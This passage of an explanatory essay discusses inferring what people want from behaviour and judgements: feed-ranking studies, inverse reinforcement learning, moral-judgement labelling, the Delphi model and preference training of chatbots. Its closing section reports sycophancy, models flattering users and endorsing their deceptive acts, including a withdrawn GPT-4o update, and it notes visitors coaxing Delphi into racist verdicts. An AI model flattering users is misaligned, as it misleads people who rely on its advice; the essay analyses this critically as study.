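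A second experiment with 753 white men gave less support to the theory. The rushed participants showed no more favouritism than the others, and neither group's favouritism was statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithm trained on the rushed choices still favoured similar people by 3.3 places, compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on the other participants' choices.

The team then asked American Facebook users to share their screens. Interviewers noted the apparent race of the person behind each of the first 60 posts in the News Feed, and the users rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each one. Among posts that the 662 users rated equally, those by people of their own race appeared about 1.2 places higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the gap was 1.1 places. A shift of about one place is small in a list of 60, but it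 was enough to put the least-wanted quarter of posts by people of the user's own race about level with the next quarter up of posts by people of other races, so the ranking evidently didn't depend much on what users said they wanted.

For 104 of the Americans, the team also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 45% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 60% of the ten they had interacted with. Judged by users' own ratings, a model trained on these interactions would overestimate how much they prefer posts by people of their own race. Users may have adjusted their ratings to look unprejudiced, but when the researchers asked 50 of them what the study was about, nobody mentioned race.

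Facebook's friend suggestions, which users say they consider more carefully, showed no detectable gap in either country. Agan and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other ways. The measurements also differed, because users rated friend suggestions by how familiar the person was, not by how much they wanted to see the suggestion.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made a similar comparison on Twitter. In February 2023, they had 806 users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that each user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted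 to see others like it. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual tweets typically vary:

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants more tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
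| Reader wants more tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement contains some information about what they want. For political tweets, though, they preferred the plain list of recent ones. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses, and someone who looked only at time spent would have concluded that people liked its choices better. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only two weeks.

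### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Computer scientists have a general method for working backwards from behaviour to wants, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the program learns to act so that the total is high. In the inverse problem, the program observes someone's actions and has to find the reward function behind them. One common version uses Bayes' rule:

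probability of a goal, given the behaviour ∝ prior probability of the goal × probability of the behaviour, given the goal

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor requires an assumption about how goals produce behaviour. A popular one is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value to them. They usually choose what they value most, but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If the pantry's owner chooses crisps over an apple 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1. Under this assumption, crisps are worth about 2.9 more to her than an apple, because e to the power of 2.94 is about 19.

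If we assume noisy rationality, we rule out systematic error and infer that whatever she chooses most often is what she wants most. That inference was wrong in the pantry example.

### One choice, four explanations

It would be better to learn from the data how rational she is, along with what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't work without further assumptions. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward function into actions. All of a person's biases belong to the planner. Suppose that the owner has taken the crisps this evening:

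| Planner | Value of crisps | Value of apple | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes what she values most | 1 | 0 | Buy more crisps |
| She takes what she values least | −1 | 0 | Get rid of the crisps |
| She takes crisps, whatever she values | 0 | 0 | It makes no difference |
| She takes salty food if she can see it | 0 | 1 | Put the crisps out of sight |

All the rows fit the observed choice perfectly but lead to different recommendations. Most people would find the second and third rows absurd and argue about the first and the last.

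More observations cannot rule out the first explanation. Suppose she puts the crisps on a high shelf every morning, which looks like an attempt to resist them. She might instead value putting crisps on shelves in the morning and eating them in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour can be explained as rational in this way. If we assign a reward of 1 to what she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, she counts as perfectly rational. If we then reverse the sign of every reward and assume she pursues the lowest reward instead of the highest, she counts as perfectly anti-rational but behaves in the same way.

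The proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so more data about her behaviour can't solve the problem. Without assumptions about her planner, any reward function fits her behaviour. Whatever a program does to help her, under at least one of these reward functions it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

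When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. A computer can run any explanation that fits to produce a complete list of what she does in each situation, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that list. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that program, such as "give 1 to everything on the list, and pick the highest", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity can't separate a sensible explanation from its mirror image either, because reversing the signs takes only another line or two.

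A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's planners would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest depends on using an ordinary programming language, because someone who already knew the right explanation could invent a language that expresses it in a single character.

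People nevertheless judge each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. The paper calls these *normative assumptions* and describes the result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The parallel isn't exact, since what a woman wants for dinner is arguably a fact about her, and Hume was writing about morals. But in practice, the pantry's designers similarly have to supply a premise about how people err, because they can't get it from the eating data.

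### When the assumption is wrong

A wrong premise can be worse than an uncertain one. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. Suppose the finished paper is worth 3 to her and the effort of writing it subtracts 1, but effort feels twice as large on the day she has to make it. On the first day, working now seems worth 3 − 2 = 1 and working tomorrow seems worth 3 − 1 = 2, so she waits. She makes the same calculation every day until the last, when the alternative to working is getting nothing, so she works.

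A rational person who planned to write the paper would do it on the first day, because she gains nothing by waiting. An observer who assumes Alice is rational will therefore take her first day of waiting as evidence that the paper is worth less than 1 to her.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated this example with two models. The first assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finally wrote it, the model could fit her behaviour only by treating it as extremely noisy, and its estimate returned almost to where it had started. The second model allowed for the possibility that she gave extra weight to immediate costs, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

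The second model did better because its designers already knew about procrastination, but there are many other ways to misread people's choices. If a man walks to a café and finds it closed, a program built on the assumption that he knew the opening hours will infer that he wanted a walk. If he keeps resetting his passwords because he forgets them, a program that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that he likes resetting them.

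Checking predictions won't necessarily expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but slight errors in how she pursues it could easily score lower. If designers choose between the models by accuracy, they will pick the first, and an AI that used it to help her would give her boring tasks indefinitely.

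### Adding a theory of mistakes

Designers can still do better than treating every choice as a want, and search engines are a successful example. Researchers who tracked searchers' eyes found that people tend to click on the first few results even when better ones appear further down. If the same page gets three times as many clicks in first place as in fifth, a designer can count each click in first place as a third of a click in fifth. Kleinberg and colleagues use this case to argue that a correction can be useful without a complete theory of the searcher's mind.

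The correction requires knowing the number three, though, and Ludwig and colleagues point out that most psychological findings about bias give only the direction of an error, not its size. For example, doctors who have just seen a run of healthy patients may expect the next one to be ill, which is called the gambler's fallacy. To remove this bias from a model of their diagnoses, a designer would need to know how much the doctors' expectations change after three healthy patients, or after ten.

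Another approach is to ask people what they want. Surveys are too expensive to cover every post, but Agan and colleagues propose using a small survey to learn which kinds of post people click on more often than their ratings would justify, then ranking similar posts lower for everyone. Without a survey, a company could compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Suppose a psychologist scores clicking at 10 for how automatic it is and commenting at 5, and users favour their own race by 6 percentage points in clicks and 4 in comments. A straight line through those points reaches 2 percentage points at a score of zero, which would be the preference after full deliberation. But the true relationship may be a curve that levels off at 3.5 percentage points, and no behaviour in the data is deliberate enough to show which is right.

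Asking people what they want has its own problems. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The list may show what they really want, or only what they would like to want. The researchers reject replacing behaviour with stated preferences altogether, because people often can't explain their own preferences. Answering a survey is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to it as well. It is sensible to assume that people answer sincerely, but their answers can't prove that they do.

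Milli and colleagues simulated a Twitter feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each user said they most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had seen. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's algorithm produced. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Part of what users wanted was apparently to hear less from their opponents. With only 20 tweets per user to choose from, the simulation couldn't show whether users would have welcomed politer opponents.

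The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. But the tie-break added a second standard, that hostility is bad, to what users said they wanted. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that attempts to correct people's preferences always bring in such judgements from outside. For example, an economist who disregards choices made under the influence of addiction has to decide what counts as addiction, which can't be determined from the choices alone.

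### Does a considered choice survive new arguments?

Ludwig and colleagues propose that software could help people reach their considered choices instead of inferring them. They call the state in which someone makes her considered choice *reflective equilibrium*, a term from Rawls. They model this on Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme in which employees discussed their savings with a consultant. A single default would have treated all the employees who met him alike, but 28% of them raised their contributions immediately, 56% committed to an increase at their next pay rise, and 16% changed nothing.

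Those figures show that people chose differently, but not whether they chose well. To find out, Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether a choice is stable, though they call the method imperfect. The designers would expose a small random sample of users to new information, different wordings and attempts at persuasion. If a user doesn't change her mind, the designers could in some circumstances assume that her choice was a considered one.

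Comparing people's answers to different versions of a question can reveal some mistakes. In a classic study, researchers asked students to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent 90% of its budget on a new plane when a rival produced a better and cheaper one. 85% said they would spend the last 10% on finishing the plane. When the researchers left out the money already spent, most students said they wouldn't. At least one of these answers can't be what the students would choose on careful thought, but we can't tell which from the comparison alone. Ludwig and colleagues say the mistake is finishing the plane, because money that nobody can get back shouldn't affect the decision. That is a good reason, but it comes from a theory of rational choice, not from the comparison.

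Stable choices are harder to interpret, because people also stick to choices out of habit, pride or inattention. Suppose 50 of 100 savers have thought carefully about their choice. If 90% of them and 60% of the others keep their choice during the test, 75 people will pass, including 30 who haven't thought carefully. The test can also fail people who have thought carefully, because someone who has concluded that two pension plans are equally good may switch between them for the slightest reason.

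Persuasion is a more serious problem, because an adviser can produce the stability that the test measures. Suppose the owner of a savings app earns a fee on one fund. The app could teach users an answer to every objection to that fund, and they would then keep their choice whatever the testers said. This can happen unintentionally if developers train an app to produce choices that pass the test. Stability is then a proxy for careful thought, and making users stubborn may be the easiest way to score well.

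Edelman and colleagues want software to distinguish people who have reconsidered what matters to them from people who have been manipulated. They suggest that people would endorse the first kind of change on further reflection. But an effectively manipulated user may also endorse her new view, however long she reflects, particularly if she uses the app to reflect.

Designers could make the test harder by using advisers with opposite leanings. Half of the savers, chosen at random, would first talk to a program that argues for paying off debts, and half to one that argues for a bigger pension. Each group would then hear the other side. If 60% of both groups end up choosing the pension, the order of the arguments made no difference overall. If 30% of those who heard the case for paying off debts first choose the pension, compared with 80% of the other group, many people have adopted whatever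 they heard first, and they might still pass the original test by sticking to that choice. Agreement between the groups would be better evidence of careful thought, though both programs could have left out the same important fact.

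## Can a model learn what ought to be done from people's moral judgements?

A company that trains a model on clicks has to guess people's values from their behaviour. It could instead show people a case, ask whether someone broke a rule or acted wrongly, and train a model on the answers. Those answers are judgements about what ought to happen, so the model's output would sound like advice. But the output would still be a prediction of what people would say about the case.

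People's answers about a case depend on the question they are asked. A *descriptive label* is an annotator's answer to a factual question about the case, such as whether a skirt is short. A *normative label* is an annotator's judgement of whether someone broke a rule or acted wrongly. A school that wants software to enforce its dress code might prefer descriptive labels because they seem more objective. The software would detect short skirts, and a line of code would then apply the rule.

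### Detecting the facts, then applying the rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same results as asking people directly. They wrote four codes, each of which forbids three things:

| Code | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or pictures on clothes; short shorts or skirts |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
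| Dogs in an apartment building | Large dogs; badly groomed dogs; dogs that appear aggressive |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language |

For each code, the team collected 2,000 photos or comments and hired people to label them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, which makes 40,000 judgements per condition for each code. In the descriptive condition, participants answered three factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation if a participant answered yes to any of them. In the normative condition, other participants read the code, decided whether the item violated it, and marked which of the three features justified their answer.

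An item violates a code if it has any of the three features, so the two methods should agree. But the descriptive labels produced more violations under all four codes. The excess averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Some items differed in the opposite direction. Regardless of direction, the average gap was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs.

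The participants differed even about the facts. For 11 of the 12 features, people were less likely to say the feature was present when they were judging a violation. Small differences of this kind add up, because one feature is enough to violate the code. Suppose 20% of people say a dog is large, 20% say it is badly groomed and 20% say it looks aggressive. If the three answers are independent, 49% of people will say yes at least once. If each figure falls to 15%, only 39% will say yes at least once.

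A third group answered the factual questions with some context, for example that the dogs should not be out of place in small indoor spaces, and their answers still differed from the direct judgements under all four codes. The team added the context to test whether the difference arose because people who read the code knew more about the situation, since a dog can be too large for an apartment without being large for a dog. For meals and dogs, the context made no detectable difference to the factual answers. The researchers also found no significant effect from asking about the violation after the facts, or from asking whether an item complied with the code rather than whether it broke it.

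Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Wrongly reporting a violation may harm the dog's owner, while wrongly describing a dog as large is only a factual mistake. As in the bail example, how sure someone needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose an annotator is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If both possible mistakes are equally bad, she should say yes, because she is more than 50% sure. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, she should say no, even though her view of the dog is the same, because she would need to be more than 67% sure to accuse the owner.

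The study didn't measure how bad participants thought each mistake was, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that the conditions differed most on close calls. The labels differed significantly for 38% of all meals, but for 63% of the meals whose descriptive labels showed at least 20% disagreement.

The team then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted the direct judgements on new items. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model, though these results varied considerably between training runs.

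These experiments show that people answer the two questions differently, but not which answer is right. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgement as the correct target because they want to automate the judgements people make. That makes sense for a school that wants software to enforce its code as teachers would. But the descriptive labels might better serve a school that wrote a strict code because its teachers were too lenient. The researchers leave open whether a judge should settle the facts first or reach a verdict and then justify it. They also cite an older experiment in which jurors who first estimated the chance that a defendant had committed the act were less likely to convict, so attention to the facts doesn't always make people harsher.

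The size of the gap may differ for real rules. The researchers chose items that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, so close calls were probably more common than in ordinary use. The judgments also had no real consequences, such as a dog owner losing an apartment.

### One written standard or many opinions

An annotator can report that a slogan on a T-shirt breaks a school's dress code and still think the code is silly. A model trained on her answers would learn to apply the code, not to judge whether the school should have it. Developers who want a model to learn people's own moral views have to ask annotators what they think is right, not just whether something breaks a rule.

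In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should choose between recording what annotators believe and having them all apply one written standard. A researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs the annotators' beliefs, while a social media company needs labels that follow its content policy. They call these approaches "descriptive" and "prescriptive", which differs from the distinction between descriptive and normative labels. Balagopalan and colleagues class both approaches as descriptive, because in both the annotators assess what a post is like, not whether its author broke a rule.

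To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
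| Apply detailed written guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who got only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinion, and they tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues complain that annotators for many datasets get this little guidance. The resulting labels neither properly represent a range of opinions nor consistently follow one standard.

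Detailed guidelines lead annotators to agree, but they can agree perfectly while applying a bad rule. A written rule has the advantage that other people can read it and object to it. This advantage is partly lost if nobody records which guideline led to which label, and *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that datasets usually omit this information.

Developers who record people's opinions have to decide whose to include and what to do when people disagree. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If most annotators aren't Black and a majority vote decides each label, the model will learn their reaction as the correct answer.

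### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi online that gave a moral verdict on almost anything a visitor typed. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*) built it from a language model they had already trained to answer common-sense questions. They then trained the model on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, a collection they named the Commonsense Norm Bank. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Most of the judgements came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

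Delphi's outputs often depend sensibly on details. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi's outputs matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of the Norm Bank cases held back from training. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023, matched them on 79.5%, and the older GPT-3 on 60.2%.

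Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that general-purpose models need explicit moral training. But Delphi was trained on examples from the same collection as the test, while GPT-4 got none. When the team gave GPT-3 some of these examples, its score rose to 82.8%. So some of Delphi's lead must come from familiarity with how these crowdworkers answer. The score also can't show whether a program gives better moral advice than people do, because it measures agreement with the crowdworkers' answers.

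Delphi's failures were easy to find. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million okay and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts and to approve of genocide. Within days the website added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms of use before asking anything. Jiang and colleagues also found cultural mistakes. For example, Delphi rated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

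The team also tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with about 6% of those that described people by wealth or class. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. The original wording could mean either that poor people are entitled to own property or that they are actually allowed to, and the second might be false in some places. Jiang and colleagues see a tension here between the world as it is and as it should be.

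### The appeal to Rawls

Jiang and colleagues trace their method to a procedure that John Rawls proposed in 1951. He wanted to collect people's judgements about particular cases and look for principles that explain them, much as a scientist looks for laws that explain observations. Nobody could do this on a large scale at the time, but crowdsourcing and neural networks now make something like it possible. The team also started from examples to limit the influence of their own moral views, though they accept that they couldn't remove those views entirely.

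Delphi differs from the procedure Rawls described in whose judgements it uses and in what it produces. Rawls wanted the considered judgements of *competent judges*, people who are reasonable, well informed and able to understand the interests of everyone involved. They also had to look into the case carefully and have nothing to gain from the answer. A crowdworker paid a few cents to rate a one-line description may meet some of these conditions, but the dataset doesn't show which. Rawls also wanted the procedure to produce principles that people could examine. Delphi produces more judgements, so someone who disagrees with its verdict about the bear has no principle to dispute.

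Rawls later decided that judgements about cases weren't enough, and that principles of justice should sometimes overrule widely held beliefs. Jiang and colleagues agree that models like Delphi need such correction. They built a version that combines Delphi's outputs with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It did 3.7% better on morally charged trick questions that visitors had put to the website, and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. The lower score on the Norm Bank isn't necessarily a fault, because a rule that corrects a prejudice the crowdworkers share should reduce agreement with them. But someone had to choose Gert's rules, so the researchers could no longer say they had left the moral decisions to the public.

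### Is a predicted judgement a judgement?

Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that the whole project is confused, because a program's output "it's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to act, whatever its developers intended.

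In reply, Jiang and colleagues say that they designed Delphi to predict people's judgements, not to state moral truths, and that they published the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. They add that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authority on everyday moral decisions, and that society should debate whether any successor should give moral advice. The website carried a warning not to use Delphi's outputs as advice.

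The reply is right about what the model estimates. A pollster who reports that 80% of Americans condemn adultery hasn't condemned it herself. But Delphi printed "it's wrong" rather than "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong", so a visitor couldn't tell whether it was predicting people's judgements or making its own. The same problem came up with the program that printed "detain". Better wording would answer much of this objection.

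Treating Delphi as a forecast of public opinion wouldn't answer all of the criticism, because researchers also used its outputs as a standard. Jiang and colleagues had it choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and others used it to steer programs in text-based games away from harmful actions. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of Talat and colleagues' critique, points out that the first Delphi paper marked some outputs as "approximately correct" because three of its authors thought so. One of these outputs was that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, a question on which doctors disagree. Checking a forecast of public opinion would have required asking the public.

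Talat and colleagues also object that the data mix morality with other things. Delphi rated drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad", which is sensible medical advice, but drinking it isn't immoral. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions deliberately, because some psychologists see no clear boundary between these and moral rules, but it is harder to justify including health for that reason.

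Another objection is that a person who disagrees with the program's verdict has nobody to argue with. The crowdworkers can't answer for a verdict on a case they never saw, and the program can't be held responsible for anything. Talat and colleagues think this matters because moral views improve through dissent and debate. This is a strong reason not to let such a program make decisions, but a weaker objection to one that only informs a person, who can still ask others, argue and take responsibility for what she does.

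### From a prediction to a reason

Whether such a program could inform anyone about right and wrong depends on a short argument:

1. The model predicts that people will call this act wrong.
2. If people call an act wrong, that is evidence that it is wrong.
3. So the model's output is evidence that the act is wrong.

The argument doesn't end in a verdict. Someone who accepts it can still conclude that the act is fine, if she has better evidence on the other side. How much the evidence is worth depends mostly on the second premise, and Bayes' rule shows why:

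odds that the act is wrong = odds beforehand × (share of wrong acts that people call wrong ÷ share of acceptable acts that people call wrong)

Suppose people call 90% of wrong acts wrong, but also 20% of acceptable ones. A wrong act is then 4.5 times as likely to be called wrong as an acceptable one, so someone who began with even odds should be 82% sure that an act is wrong after hearing that people call it wrong. If she hears this instead from a model that matches people's answers 92.8% of the time and makes its mistakes at random, she should be 78% sure. A model that predicted people's answers perfectly would only raise this to 82%.

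Now suppose the act belongs to an area where people are prejudiced, and they also call 90% of the acceptable acts in that area wrong. The ratio is then 1, so their opinion is no evidence of whether the act is wrong, and neither is a perfect prediction of their opinion.

Asking more people doesn't solve this. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close. Averaging cancelled out the visitors' individual errors, but it can't remove a systematic error such as a shared prejudice.

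### When the consensus was wrong

Talat and colleagues point out that slavery in the nineteenth century and homophobia in the twentieth had wide support in the United States. Suppose developers in 1850 had paid free white citizens of a slave state to judge whether it was wrong to help a slave escape. Most would probably have said yes, and a model trained on their answers would have correctly predicted their judgements of new cases. The first premise would have been true, but anyone who relied on the model's output would have been badly misled about what they ought to do.

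The developers could have done better by asking enslaved people as well. Rawls's conditions would also have helped, since slave owners had a great deal to gain from the answer. But a wider sample isn't always enough. Talat and colleagues note that in some parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma. Even in a perfectly representative survey there, the prejudiced majority would outvote Roma respondents.

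These cases show that agreement doesn't guarantee truth, but they don't show that moral judgements are worthless as evidence. We have to trust some moral judgements, including many that are widely shared today, to know that the defenders of slavery were wrong. Some old judgements, such as those against murder and betrayal, have also survived centuries of argument. A more reasonable lesson is to trust a consensus less when the people who hold it benefit from the practice in question, or when the people harmed by the practice had no say. Readers can't tell from Delphi's output whether either is the case.

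What counts as a mistaken consensus also depends on what morality is. A *moral realist* believes that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. She would say that slavery was wrong in 1850 and that the people who approved of it were mistaken, much as people can be mistaken about the weight of an ox. The second premise is then a claim about how reliable people are, and she needs some reason to believe it. She can't check moral judgements by measurement, as the visitors at the fair could check their guesses by weighing the ox.

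A *moral relativist* believes that an act can be wrong only by the standards of some society or person. If she means a society's standards, the second premise looks almost certain, because what is wrong in a society is then nearly the same as what that society condemns. Predicting its judgements would come close to determining what is wrong, but only for that society at that time. Delphi's data come mainly from one section of the American public, so its outputs would have little authority in India, or in the United States once opinions have changed.

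This version of relativism also implies that someone who helped a slave escape in 1850 acted wrongly by the standards of the time. Many people take that as a reason to reject it. A relativist can answer that slave-owning Americans professed to believe in liberty and equality, and that these deeper standards condemned slavery. But she then has to distinguish between a society's standards and what its members say about particular cases. A model like Delphi predicts only what they say, so she, like the realist, needs an argument for inferring what is right from what people say.

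Talat and colleagues don't say which view they hold. They call it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, because morality has no single answer that anyone can verify. Yet they call discrimination against Roma unethical even where most people approve of it, which requires some standard other than majority opinion. The two claims are compatible if the first means only that nobody can verify a moral answer by measurement.

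Realists and relativists can largely agree about etiquette. Talking loudly in a library is rude mainly because people there mind it, so a visitor needs little more than a good prediction that they will mind. Many of Delphi's everyday verdicts are of this kind. Someone with an allergy should ask a doctor whether a soy drink is safe, because the answer doesn't depend on what people think of it. Whether it is wrong to kill a bear to please a child may not depend on opinion either, but there is no expert on that question whom everyone would accept. People's judgements are some of the best evidence available. Their reasons are often more useful than their verdicts, because a reason can be checked against the case at hand, but Delphi was trained on verdicts without most of the reasons behind them.

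## Do language models predict people or advise them?

Delphi gave little besides moral verdicts, but people can ask a general chatbot for advice on almost anything. Developers train such chatbots on human behaviour in two stages, each with a different target.

The first stage produces a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. The developers run it on an enormous amount of human writing and adjust it until it gives a high probability to the word that comes next. If someone types "Should I leave my job to open a café?" into a base model, it may reasonably predict an answer, because forum posts like this often get replies, or three more worried sentences from the same poster.

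In the second stage, the developers turn the base model into an assistant. In the best-known method, people called raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use these picks to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, r, so that

chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r of A − r of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88%. So the reward model is a model of human decisions, like the ruling model in the bail example, but it predicts raters' picks instead of judges' rulings.

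The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The result is an *aligned model*. (A popular shortcut skips the separate reward model but aims at the same result.) Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the model that balances score and penalty best:

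new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the scores count for more. Suppose the base model would give the café question one of three answers:

| Answer | Base model | Score | Aligned model, β = 1 | Aligned model, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't do it" | 50% | 0 | 18% | 4% |
| "It depends on your savings" | 30% | 1 | 29% | 16% |
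| "Go for it" | 20% | 2 | 53% | 80% |

The rarest answer in human writing has become the most common one. Lowering the temperature in the chess programs made the most popular move more likely, whereas training here makes the best-liked answer more likely, even if few people would have written it. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) points out that if a base model already matches how people respond, training it on any such scores will make it match them less well, unless every answer scores the same. This happens even when people wrote all the answers and judged between them.

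"Go for it" is worded as a recommendation, but it is based on raters' tendency to approve of such answers. Researchers often don't explain why approval should be the standard. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. The 75 papers that treated this as a matter of satisfying preferences typically accounted for the values behind those preferences only through the ratings.

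Developers train models on raters' approval, but also on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a rater's opinion doesn't matter. They can't do the latter with the café question because nobody has an answer key for it.

### When approval rewards flattery

Raters' approval is a proxy for good advice, but a rater can approve of an answer because it is pleasant. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful.

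Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the base model is equally likely to produce a frank answer and a flattering one. If raters thought carefully, they would score the frank answer one point higher. But they also enjoy agreement, which adds 1.5 points to the flattering answer and puts it half a point ahead, so they pick it 62% of the time. The aligned model also gives the flattering answer 62% of the time when β is 1, and 92% of the time when β is 0.2.

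Training has turned a mild weakness that raters share into something the model does almost every time. The weakness is a systematic error, so more ratings from people who share it would only confirm the half-point lead.

Real raters do seem to prefer answers that agree with them or flatter them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed human preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it flattered users. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried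 the update before its release had seemed to like it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, talking to a flattering model about a personal conflict made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

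The 50% figure doesn't by itself measure error, since some of those users may have been in the right and the people judging them too harsh. The ratings are more worrying, because a company that relied on them to detect bad advice would have concluded that the flattering model was better.

### Predicting players in games

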